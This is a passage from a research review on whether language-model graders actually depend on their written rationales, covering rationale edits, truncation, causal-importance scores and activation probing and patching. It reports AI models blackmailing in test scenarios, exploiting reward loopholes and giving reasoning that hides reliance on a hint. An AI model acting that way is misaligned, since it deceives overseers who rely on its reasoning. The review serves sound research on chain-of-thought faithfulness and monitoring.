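The breakdown makes this less certain. Accuracy fell to 17.2% on true claims but only to 73.4% on false ones. The model followed justifications against a claim 85.6% of the time and justifications in favour of one only 26.6% of the time. Devasier suggests that hiding verdict words weakens supportive justifications more. "Hoax" and "fake news" still reveal a negative verdict, while "confirmed" is ambiguous without its context. When the signal is weak, the model seems to default to a verdict of false. Some of the lost accuracy on true claims may therefore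 come from that default and not from the bad reasons. A correct justification with the same kinds of words hidden would be a useful control, but it is unclear from the paper whether the human-written ones had them hidden.

LLaDA also shows that a verdict can respond to reasons in an experiment without depending on them in normal use. Normally, the model settled on a verdict in its first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier delayed the verdict until 90% of the justification was written, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, because the model's own errors led it to abandon a correct first choice. This gap between experiment and normal use is less of a problem for an ordinary grader that writes its reasons first, since those reasons are always in its context when it gives its formal verdict. Devasier's result also comes from one unusual model and may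 not carry over to ordinary graders.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a much wider test on twelve open reasoning models and 7,186 problems. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this text at the start of each model's thinking and let the model continue from there. One of the seven tasks was deciding whether to accept a research paper, which is close to what graders do.

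A model passed the test on a problem if it met three conditions. Its normal output had to argue consistently for its answer. Its output after the insertion also had to be consistent, or explain what was wrong with the inserted reasoning. The insertion also had to change the position taken in the model's later reasoning or its answer. The researchers counted only cases where the inserted text disagreed with the model's original view.

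The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their output after the insertion was inconsistent and less often because the insertion had no influence. This is some of the better evidence that written reasoning often affects what a model does next, though it may not change the final answer. For instance, the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often changed position in their reasoning but gave the same final answer.

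Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), and higher for paper review (58%) and legal decisions (70%). Han and colleagues think this is because an error in mathematics has to be fixed before the solution can work, while an argument can go in several defensible directions. If so, a grader comparing two chat answers may follow inserted reasons more readily than one checking a proof. However, the paper-review figure comes from fewer than half the cases, because in the rest o3's flawed reasoning matched the model's original view.

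Under the third condition, a model can fail even when it has clearly read and used the inserted reasoning. Suppose it responds to that reasoning by writing "that step is wrong because the units don't match" and returns to its original answer. Its later reasoning and its answer both match its original position, so the paper's formula counts the insertion as having had no influence. The score therefore doesn't distinguish models that ignore a bad reason from models that point out the error.

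### What a good edit needs

The edit has to reverse which answer the rationale favours, and it is better if the edited rationale is still true. In the presentation example, it could say that A is kind but offers the user little help, while B explains the problem and names a treatment that works. Both statements describe the answers fairly, and together they favour B. If the grader still votes for A, it can't be because it detected a false statement. Swapping the letters, so that the rationale says B comforts the user and A sounds clinical, would make the rationale false, and a good grader should reject it because it can see both answers.

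Han and colleagues, by contrast, needed insertions that contained an error. Each had to be coherent, believable to a non-expert and sufficient to lead a reader to one specific wrong answer. GPT-5 checked the insertions against these criteria, and the researchers discarded 1,313 of the 8,499.

Neither the edited text nor the original rationale can state a verdict, even in its opening words, because the grader could copy it. Devasier's result suggests that removing the whole sentence is safer than hiding single words, which can leave one side's reasons weaker than the other's. Even then, strongly worded reasons may reveal the verdict, and there is no sharp line between a reason and a conclusion.

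The edit also has to sound like something the grader would write. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this with models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model or context had almost no effect when inserted into the reasoning, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Replacements sampled from the same model at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases removing the blackmail entirely. Han and colleagues' insertions all came from o3, so their results may understate how much the tested models rely on their own reasoning.

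This means it's better to sample rationales from a grader than to write them ourselves. We could have the grader judge the same pair 20 times, take one rationale that favours A and one that favours B, remove any stated verdicts, and see which way it votes after each. If all 20 rationales favour A, we have to write one for B.

Finally, we need to know how often the verdict changes when an edit changes nothing important. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) gives an automatic reviewer papers with edits that damage their logic and papers with edits that preserve their meaning. People checked the damaging edits and judged 88% of the changes to the logic correct. The same approach would work for rationales, with a neutral paraphrase as the comparison.

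Suppose reversing the reasons changes 45 of 100 verdicts and paraphrasing them changes 15. The reasons' meaning then accounts for about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. With 30 pairs instead of 100, the margin would be about 22 points, so a small test could easily miss moderate dependence on the reasons.

Even with these precautions, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove a bypass. The grader may have corrected an error in the edited text, with or without writing the correction out. Letting it write another sentence or two before voting can help show whether it did. If it writes "in fact, B never comforts the user", it has checked the reason against the answers. Comparing the two ways of reversing a rationale, with false claims or with a change of emphasis, also helps. A grader that rejects false claims but changes its vote when the emphasis changes is probably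 using its reasons and checking them. If it keeps the same verdict under both, and the pair is close enough for either verdict to be reasonable, a bypass is more likely.

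## Cutting the reasoning short to see when the verdict is settled

A truncation test only removes text from a rationale, so it avoids a problem with editing, which adds text the grader may not treat as its own. The experimenter cuts the rationale off at several points and makes the grader give its verdict immediately each time. If the grader gives the same verdict after one sentence as after ten, it probably didn't need the last nine sentences to reach that verdict.

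Lanham, Chen and colleagues called this test "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of its reasoning on each question, mostly three to six sentences long. They cut each sample short after zero sentences, then one, then two, and so on, and each time asked the model for its most likely answer. Then they checked whether each answer matched the one the model gave after the full reasoning.

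On three sets of science questions that the model already answered well, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. But the gain in accuracy was a poor guide to how much the reasoning mattered. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet it affected the answers more than on any set except AQuA. The verdicts in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests of graders may therefore have depended on the rationales, even though the rationales had little effect on accuracy.

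Newer models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, cut short the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and forced an answer. They also asked a second model whether the partial reasoning had reached an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the start, long before the second model could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the second model's readings both started near chance and improved at similar rates, though the forced answers stayed further ahead of the readings for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1. A grader might likewise decide clear-cut pairs before writing anything and work out the hard ones as it writes, so an average over all pairs could hide both patterns.

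### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the truncation test into a single score. They cut the reasoning after each token and record p_k, the probability of the model's final answer given the first k tokens. If the reasoning has T tokens, p_T is the probability after all of it. Causal importance is the average distance between the two:

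causal importance = (1 / T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With m as the midpoint of p and r,

JS(p, r) = ½ D(p, m) + ½ D(r, m)

D(p, m) = p ln(p / m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − m)).

With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats.

Suppose a grader writes four sentences of reasoning about the presentation example, then gives answer A a 95% probability. We can cut the reasoning after each sentence, rather than after each token, to keep the sum short.

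| Last sentence before the cut | Probability of A | JS from the final 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The user feels humiliated. | 0.50 | 0.1423 |
| Both answers give practical advice. | 0.50 | 0.1423 |
| B explains the problem in clinical terms. | 0.60 | 0.0974 |
| A comforts the user first. | 0.95 | 0 |

The average is 0.0955 nats. If the grader had been 95% sure of A at every cut, its score would have been zero.

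Yu and colleagues go too far when they interpret a score of zero as meaning that the answer depends only on the question. The measure only compares the reasoning with shorter versions of itself. A grader that gives A a 95% probability before it writes anything might still switch to B if its rationale supported B. Swapping the reasons would test whether the verdict changes with them, while truncation only shows whether the grader needed its rationale to reach the verdict.

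Their second measure is sufficiency. They delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from what is left, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. For a grader, this would test whether the reasoning logically fits the verdict, not whether the grader relied on that reasoning to reach it.

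Sufficiency would also need changes for graders. With only two possible verdicts, a reader that guessed at random would agree with itself half the time. Deleting the verdict "A" everywhere would also turn "A comforts the user" into "comforts the user", so the reader couldn't tell which answer the reason was about. Deleting only the words that state the verdict would be better.

### A low ceiling for two-way verdicts

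Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with many possible answers over tasks with two. This makes a big difference to the scores. If the answer to a mathematics problem has a probability of 1% before the reasoning and 95% after it, the divergence between those points is 0.565 nats. An undecided grader starts at 50%, so reaching 95% gives a divergence of only 0.142. Even if it becomes completely certain, the most it can score is

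JS(0.5, 1) = ½ × [½ ln(2/3) + ½ ln 2] + ½ ln(4/3) = 0.216 nats.

Thresholds from tasks with many answers therefore don't carry over. In one comparison, Yu and colleagues count causal importance below 0.15 as low. A grader that stayed undecided until its last word and ended 95% sure would score at most 0.142, so it would count as low despite needing the whole rationale. They don't specify the base of the logarithm in their formula. In base 2, every score would be 1.44 times as high, which would put this grader above the threshold, but its maximum score would still be well below the maximum on tasks with many answers.

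One solution is to divide a grader's score by the highest score it could have got if it had started undecided and ended just as sure. In the example, that is 0.0955 / 0.1423, or 67%. The result can exceed 100% if the grader starts out much surer of its verdict than it ends up, or if it first leans towards the other answer. For instance, if the probability of A starts at 5% and ends at 95%, the divergence is 0.495 nats. Such reversals are worth checking individually, since something in the rationale may have changed the grader's verdict.

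### Training on correct answers alone

Yu and colleagues used their measures to see how reasoning changes when a model is rewarded only for its final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, this way on 40 kinds of puzzles and calculations. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On matrix problems, the model's reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. By the end of its training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, another model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

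To check whether Qwen2.5-3B needed its reasoning, they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, the version that reasoned was about 5 percentage points less accurate on average than the version that answered directly. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. This supports both the measures and the finding, because the tasks with low scores were the ones where the model could do without reasoning.

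Training on answers alone doesn't always have this effect. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn to use their reasoning when a task is too hard to learn without it. Tasks with higher causal importance before training also tended to have higher causal importance after it (rank correlation 0.40). If graders are similar, one that doesn't rely on its rationales before training may not rely on them afterwards.

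These models were trained much like graders rewarded only for correct verdicts, though they weren't graders themselves. Lai's and Binghai Wang's teams found that such graders' reasons came to match human reasons less closely. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the verdicts may also come to depend less on those reasons. Rewarding a grader for matching reference reasons would keep its reasons from shrinking to a placeholder, but wouldn't by itself make the verdict depend on them. It could even make the problem harder to notice, since unused reasons would still be detailed and relevant. Yu and colleagues raised both measures by first training on a stronger model's reasoning or by rewarding the measures directly.

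*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses truncation to catch models that exploit loopholes, such as a problem ID that gives away the answer. A model that uses the loophole can earn its reward after only a small part of its reasoning. On mathematics problems, truncation detected cheating over 65% better than the strongest monitor, a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. A grader that judges by length should also settle on a verdict early, even for pairs that are hard to judge. Comparing pairs of similar difficulty could help distinguish it from a grader that settles early because the pair is easy.

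### Removing the reasoning altogether

The most extreme truncation leaves no reasoning at all. Some models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, that users can switch off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 graders both ways on a benchmark called RewardBench. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, chose the better answer this often:

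| Category | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The average gain was about 10 points. Thinking generally helped, but on safety this grader did better with a list of criteria and no thinking, at 95.3%.

Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter grader less sensitive to most irrelevant cues. When the answers were swapped, it gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time with thinking, up from 83.4% without. When another model padded the worse answer with extra words, consistency rose from 73.9% to 83.5%. But on the hard chat pairs, thinking made the grader slightly more sensitive to labels naming an answer's author, and consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

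Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, using Qwen3 graders of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, but on safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made the verdicts worse. In some of the failures they examined, the reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. This is a reason to think the verdicts depended on the reasoning, since it probably couldn't have made them worse otherwise.

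Stronger graders may depend less on writing out their reasoning. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), most graders' verdicts became less consistent when they had to answer without writing an explanation. On hard pairs, consistency got 52% worse for Qwen3-30B, while a few top models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

These comparisons show that reasoning often helps, but not which verdicts it helped with. On hard chat, Jayarao and colleagues' grader gained 18.7 points by thinking, so at least 24% of its correct verdicts (18.7 / 78.8) would have been wrong without it. On ordinary chat, the same calculation gives 1%. The true shares may be higher, because thinking can also turn right verdicts into wrong ones. Even when thinking changed a verdict, the reasons the grader gave may not be the ones that changed it. For example, it might have found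 an arithmetic error while thinking and then written a rationale about tone.

### Which steps matter and which only seem to

A forced verdict shows what a grader would say if it had to stop writing at the cut. Another test is to let the grader continue from the cut many times and record the verdicts it reaches. *Thought Branches* describes such a test on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide from a résumé whether to interview a job candidate. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed it strongly towards no. Sentences about things unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against the candidate 99% of the time, but this sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier reasoning had already led to that decision.

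Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* to test whether readers can tell which steps matter. They generated 50 continuations from each step of Qwen3 models' solutions to mathematics problems. A step's effect is how much it changes the share of continuations that reach the model's original answer. In one solution, a sentence suggesting an error "in the problem setup" had no effect. A later sentence suggesting that the error might be in the coordinates of point A raised the share from about 52% to 94%, although the two sentences look about equally important. For Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off, only about 2% of steps had an effect clearly larger than 10 percentage points.

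A step can be necessary and still have no measured effect. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Working out part of the expression doesn't change the model's chance of success, because it would have done that work in every continuation anyway. Similarly, a grader that always checks the arithmetic in an answer might reach the same verdict in all 50 continuations, even though it couldn't judge the pair without the check. Forcing a verdict before the check would reveal that the grader needs it.

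The same problem affects one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. With thinking on, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, up from 24%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to respond. But the continuations included all of its later thinking, so the model may instead have become more reliable at solving problems by writing out its thinking.

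Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to estimate each step's effect from the text. They scored how well each model ranked the important steps above the others. Random ranking scored about 0.02, and even a perfect reader could expect only about 0.5 to 0.6 because the measured effects were noisy. The best model scored a ninth of this limit on problems like those in the training data and a sixth of it on a different dataset.

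Training the readers on measured effects helped, but mostly on solutions with wrong answers. On new problems from the same datasets, the trained readers scored 0.28 to 0.30 on wrong solutions and 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Du and colleagues note that the wrong solutions may have been easier partly because their important step was often the one that stated the answer.

This matters for meta-judges, which also assess importance from text. Lai and colleagues' meta-judge can find the factors that a rationale presents as decisive, but Du and colleagues' results suggest that it would struggle to tell which ones actually influenced the grader's verdict. All three matching rewards give credit only for correct verdicts, and the readers did worst on correct solutions. A short rationale may be easier to assess than a mathematics solution with dozens of steps, so the figures may not apply to rationales.

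### When a forced verdict misleads

Graders don't normally have to stop partway through a rationale, and they may respond oddly when they do. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) forced graders to give a verdict before writing anything. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 graders would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, almost always because the grader chose whichever answer came first. When the graders could write before deciding, swapping the answers changed the verdict 47.5% of the time.

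An undecided grader may therefore seem very confident at an early cut. Suppose that, when forced to answer early, it gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, and that it always ends up 95% sure of A after writing its reasons. If A comes first, the grader looks as if it had settled on A from the start, and the early cuts add nothing to its causal importance. If A comes second, each early cut adds 0.495 nats. The grader depends on its reasons equally in both cases. Averaging the early probabilities over the two orders before calculating the score gives 50%, which better describes an undecided grader.

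Forced answers can also miss a decision the model has already made. Boppana and colleagues found that, in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, forced answers predicted the final answer less accurately than the models' internal activations did. They suggest that the artificial prompt may be partly responsible.

Verdicts stated in the rationale cause a different problem. If a rationale opens with "Response A is the better choice because", the grader can copy that choice at every later cut, so the verdict looks settled whatever the reasons contribute. A verdict in the last sentence can make the choice look unsettled until the end. If the grader in the worked example had ended with "So A is better" instead of a reason, its probabilities, and therefore its score, could have been the same even though its last sentence gave no reason. Removing any stated verdict before making the cuts helps with both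 problems.

Reasons can occasionally change a verdict that the grader has already given. Villuri and colleagues looked at cases where graders opened with a verdict and then kept writing. Across four graders, the final verdict differed from the opening one in 37 of 1,113 cases (3.3%). Llama-3.1-8B never changed its verdict, while Qwen3-4B did in 5.5% of cases.

A verdict can also settle early because the first reason was enough. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning can be faithful even when the conclusion was certain before the model wrote it. Binghai Wang and colleagues' graders learn to list their most important reason first, so a grader that relies on that reason should settle on its verdict soon after writing it. Suppose it writes ten reasons of equal length, and is 50% sure of its verdict until it finishes the first and 95% sure from then on. Its causal importance would be about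 0.014 nats, barely above the zero for a grader that had decided before writing.

Two more checks would distinguish these graders. One forces a verdict before any reasons are given, with the answers in both orders. The other replaces the first reason with one that supports the other answer, then forces a verdict right after it. If the grader is undecided before any reasons, chooses A when the first reason is that A comforts the user, and chooses B when that reason is replaced with one for B, then its verdict depends on the first reason, even if the other nine change nothing.

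## Looking for the verdict inside the grader

The tests described so far change what a grader reads or writes and then check its verdict. When a grader's weights are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A language model runs each token through a series of layers, and one run through all of them is called a forward pass. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for the token, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

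Suppose a grader has read both answers in the presentation example and is about to vote for A, the kind one. A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from the grader's activations. We might train one on 500 other pairs to predict which answer people preferred, then apply it to this pair. The probe doesn't change how the grader runs.

Three other tools change the activations while the grader runs. Steering adds a vector to them, such as the average difference in activations between pairs where B wins and pairs where A wins. Ablation removes part of them, for example by setting one component's output to zero. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another run. For example, we could swap the two answers so that the kind one is B, run the grader again, and copy the activations at one position and layer from that run into the original one. If the verdict then changes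 to B, the copied activations carried enough information to change it.

### Reading, changing and using

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims about information inside a grader. Decodability means a probe can predict the information from the activations. Causal influence means changing the activations changes the verdict. Causal use means that the grader relied on the information to reach its own verdict.

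A probe may be able to tell from a grader's activations which answer has bullet points even if the grader ignores formatting, so decoding a feature doesn't show that the grader uses it. Changing the verdict by steering the activations doesn't show this either, because steering can add a stronger signal than the grader ever produces by itself. Even if the grader does use the feature, it may not rely on its written rationale. It could use a judgment of kindness that it formed while reading the answers and ignore what it later wrote about kindness.

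Mukherjee and Sitaram's results show how much the information that can be decoded from a grader can differ from the information it uses. They tested 50 graders on LLMBar-adversarial, a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel position bias.

| Method of choosing an answer | Agreement with people |
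|---|---|
| The grader's verdict | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removing surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probe was right 39 percentage points more often than the grader's verdicts were. So on average, for at least 39% of pairs, the probe found the better answer from the grader's activations while the grader chose the worse one.

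Much of that information was about length, since choosing the shorter answer works almost as well. After the researchers removed nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, the probe still reached 68.6%. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's advantage over the verdict was larger where length predicted the human label better (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length is almost useless, the probe scored 54.8% and the order-averaged verdict 54.5%. The probe had no advantage when graders scored single answers against a rubric.

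The probe also learned from human labels, which the grader never saw, so it shows what someone could extract from the activations, not what the grader concluded. The same limit applies to what Sadhu and colleagues read from hidden states in their test of swapped legal authorities.

### Changing the verdict from inside

To test causal influence, Mukherjee and Sitaram patched activations in 41 of the graders. They took activations from a run with the answers swapped, as in the example above, and inserted them at the position where the grader gives its verdict. They tried ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per grader and recorded the shallowest depth at which the patch flipped most of the verdicts. The median depth was 58% of the way through the layers.

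They also tried to read the verdict directly by applying the model's output step to each layer's activations. This method first produced the final verdict at a median depth of about 0.91. In 34 of the 39 graders with both measurements, patching worked at a shallower depth than reading. The middle layers apparently hold information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the output step can't yet decode.

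The 0.58 figure is a rough estimate, because it rests on only ten depths and about ten pairs per grader. It also varies with the task. When graders scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth.

The ablations come closer to showing causal use, because they remove something the grader normally has. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing a few selected heads cut position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing heads selected on one benchmark also cut the bias by 51% on others. This is good evidence that the graders normally use those heads when answer order sways them. In a grader that writes rationales, the same heads could affect the verdict directly or by slanting the reasons first.

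Removing a representation of length changed the graders' length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but their agreement with people didn't improve. Removing a bad influence evidently doesn't make a grader rely on better information.

Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have shown decodability and causal influence but not causal use. One result supports this caution. How early a patch could flip a grader's verdict was almost unrelated to how much the probe improved on that verdict (correlation 0.06).

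In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced graders' judgments in finer detail, through the connections between components, to explain why the same grader gives conflicting judgments when the output format changes. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

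Feldhus and colleagues compared runs on prompts that deserved high and low ratings, then copied the most important connections from one run into the other. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, copying at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating. Many of the components were the same whether the grader gave a number or a yes-or-no label. They call this shared part the latent evaluator and think that separate components near the output turn its judgment into the requested format.

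Removing the latent evaluator made the ratings collapse. Removing it also cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, though removing an equal number of random components cut the score to 20%. The latent evaluator in that model is therefore fairly specialised for rating, but other abilities also depend on it.

Feldhus and colleagues then copied the model's activations from a run where it gave five stars into a run where it would have answered "No". On RewardBench, this switched Qwen2.5-7B's verdict every time, but Gemma-3-27B's only 5.3% of the time, on a small sample. They attribute such failures mostly to the output components, but acknowledge that the copied pattern may be specific to one format.

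These graders rated the text without writing reasons, so the study doesn't show whether a grader that has just written its reasons applies this machinery to the answers, to those reasons, or to both.

### Depth is not time

The finding that the verdict forms 58% of the way through refers to depth within a single forward pass. A rationale takes hundreds of forward passes, so the figure doesn't show that the grader decides before it finishes its rationale.

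Suppose a grader with 40 layers writes a 300-token rationale and then its verdict. It runs through all 40 layers for each token of the rationale before it starts the pass that produces the verdict. A depth of 0.58 is around layer 23 of that last pass, so by then the grader has had about 23 layers in which to draw on everything it wrote. Even a decision at layer 1 of that pass would come after the whole rationale.

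To find out whether the verdict came before the reasons, we have to look at earlier positions in the text. Mukherjee and Sitaram's patches at the verdict position can't show this. Their appendix lists a "CoT pre-commit" figure of about 0.80 (CoT means written reasoning), but it doesn't explain how they measured it.

The verdict position can also be the wrong place to look. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives the example of a grader that reaches its verdict in its written reasoning, so that the verdict token only copies it. A patch at that token might change the copying step without showing us how the grader reached its verdict.

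*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) divides activations into a grid by layer and by stage of the written reasoning. Faithful and unfaithful reasoning differed most clearly near the middle layers during the final stage. A classifier using the whole grid averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy on Qwen3 across five datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The strongest alternative averaged 65.5%, and the early-answering test about 61%. But the classifier learns from existing labels of faithfulness and doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't establish that an answer depends on the written reasoning when those labels are wrong or mean something else.

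### Before and after the written text

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes at different points in the text. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's opinion, and called the reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present. They kept only reasoning that didn't appear to mention the hint.

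The probes could partly predict which responses would be motivated before the models had written anything. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random motivated case above a random other case, was 65–82%, compared with 50% for guessing. These early probes were about as good as GPT-5-nano, which read all of the reasoning, at separating motivated answers from those that would have matched the hint anyway. Probes applied at the end were better than GPT-5-nano.

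This could mean that the model chose the hinted answer before writing reasons for it. But the early probes may also detect that a question is hard for the model. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it is uncertain, even if it chooses its answer while writing.

The probes for the hint itself recovered it well even when the model didn't follow it, so detecting a hint inside a model doesn't show that the model relied on it. With Qwen on general-knowledge questions, a probe at layer 20 identified the expert's suggested answer with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, but they leave open whether the features their probes detect cause motivated reasoning.

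Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed for the answer itself. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, a probe applied just before the model began reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 90%. The AUC was lower on logical deduction (69–88%), where the models generally gained most from writing out their reasoning.

Another of their tests points away from a bypass, though that result looks like strong evidence for one. On an anachronism-spotting task, the probes scored 99% or more in every model. Yet when the researchers replaced correct reasoning with reasoning that implied the wrong answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. An answer can therefore be predictable before a model writes its reasons and still change when those reasons change.

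Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed more answers than steering them equally far in unrelated directions. In one case, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to match. The steering continued while the model wrote, so it could have changed the answer by changing the reasoning. In other cases, the model wrote true statements and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which is better evidence that the steering bypassed the text.

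*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on graders that reason in writing. It tests whether they notice flawed mathematical reasoning when the final answer is right. The best of nine leading models, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4% of these flaws, and GPT-5 caught 51.6%.

The researchers took cases where open-weight graders had accepted a flawed solution. They changed the solution's final answer by one, saved the activations at the answer's tokens, and copied them into a run on the original solution. This flipped 52–86% of the verdicts, depending on the grader. The graders' written reasoning also changed, excusing the flaws less and objecting to them more.

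They also used probes at ten points in the reasoning to estimate the probability that the grader internally represented the solution as valid. For the solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B, the estimate started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. When the grader judged correctly, the estimate stayed close to 0% or 100% throughout, though they had trained the probes on cases like these. GPT-oss-20B may therefore decide some cases almost immediately and others as it writes, which would fit the truncation results on easy and hard questions.

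The patch shows that the solution's final answer influences the verdict. But the grader read that answer before it wrote anything, and the patch changed both its reasoning and its verdict. The answer could have influenced the verdict through the written reasoning, independently of it, or both. We have to hold the written reasons fixed to separate these routes.

### Patching as a test of explanations

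*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses patching to compare which parts of a model produce its answer and which produce its explanation. In one example, two girls decorate a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains, and the model must say whether the curtains are red. Changing "blue" to "red" in the description changes the correct answer from no to yes. The researchers then copy activations from the original run into the run with the changed description, one position and layer at a time, and measure how far each restores the original answer. They do the same for the explanation and compare the two sets of results.

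A score of 1 means the maps have the same pattern. Across three tasks and three sizes of Gemma 2, the versions trained to follow instructions always scored higher than the base versions, but their scores were still only 0.11 to 0.51.

The models wrote their explanations after their answers, so the method can't test whether the answers depended on the explanations. A high score means the answer and the explanation came from the same parts of the input, as they would if they had a common cause.

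Sathyanarayanan and colleagues test something closer to dependence. They take a run with written reasoning and replace the activations at the reasoning's positions with activations from a run without it. Then they measure how far the log-probability of a reference answer falls, and compare this with the fall after replacing the same number of random other positions:

mediation index = (reasoning drop − random drop) / (reasoning drop + random drop)

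If replacing the reasoning's activations lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and replacing random activations lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The index is zero if the random replacement causes the larger drop or if both drops are tiny.

On a set of yes-or-no questions, the index averaged over all layers was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. The near-zero result for Qwen3-8B is relevant because Lai and colleagues built their smaller grader on that model, but it comes from a different task and from the model before their training.

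Averaging over layers can also hide a strong effect at a single layer. An index of 0.5 at one of 36 layers and zero at the others averages 0.014. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that a late patch can miss information the model has already moved from the reasoning to other positions. The paper's results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which may be a copying error, so its comparisons between models need some caution.

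### A patching test for rationales

A version for graders would start with one input and two rationales, a sound one that favours A and a reversed one that favours B. The precautions for text edits still apply, and both rationales must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The grader reads the input with each rationale and then gives only its verdict. We copy activations from the run with the reversed rationale into the run with the sound one, once at the rationale's positions and once at the input's, and compare how far each copy moves the verdict.

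However, we can't learn more from this simple version than from swapping the text. The grader processes the input before the rationale, so the input's activations are identical in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. Copying the rationale's activations at every layer has the same effect as replacing its words. We can use both results to check that the code works.

A third run swaps the two answers but keeps the sound rationale word for word. We can copy its input activations into the first run while holding the rationale's activations at their original values, since the new input would otherwise change them too. Any change in the verdict then comes from the answers without passing through the rationale.

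We can also copy only the rationale's activations from the third run. The rationale's words are the same in both runs, so any change comes from information about the answers that is in those activations but not in the words. Editing the text can't isolate the effect of that information.

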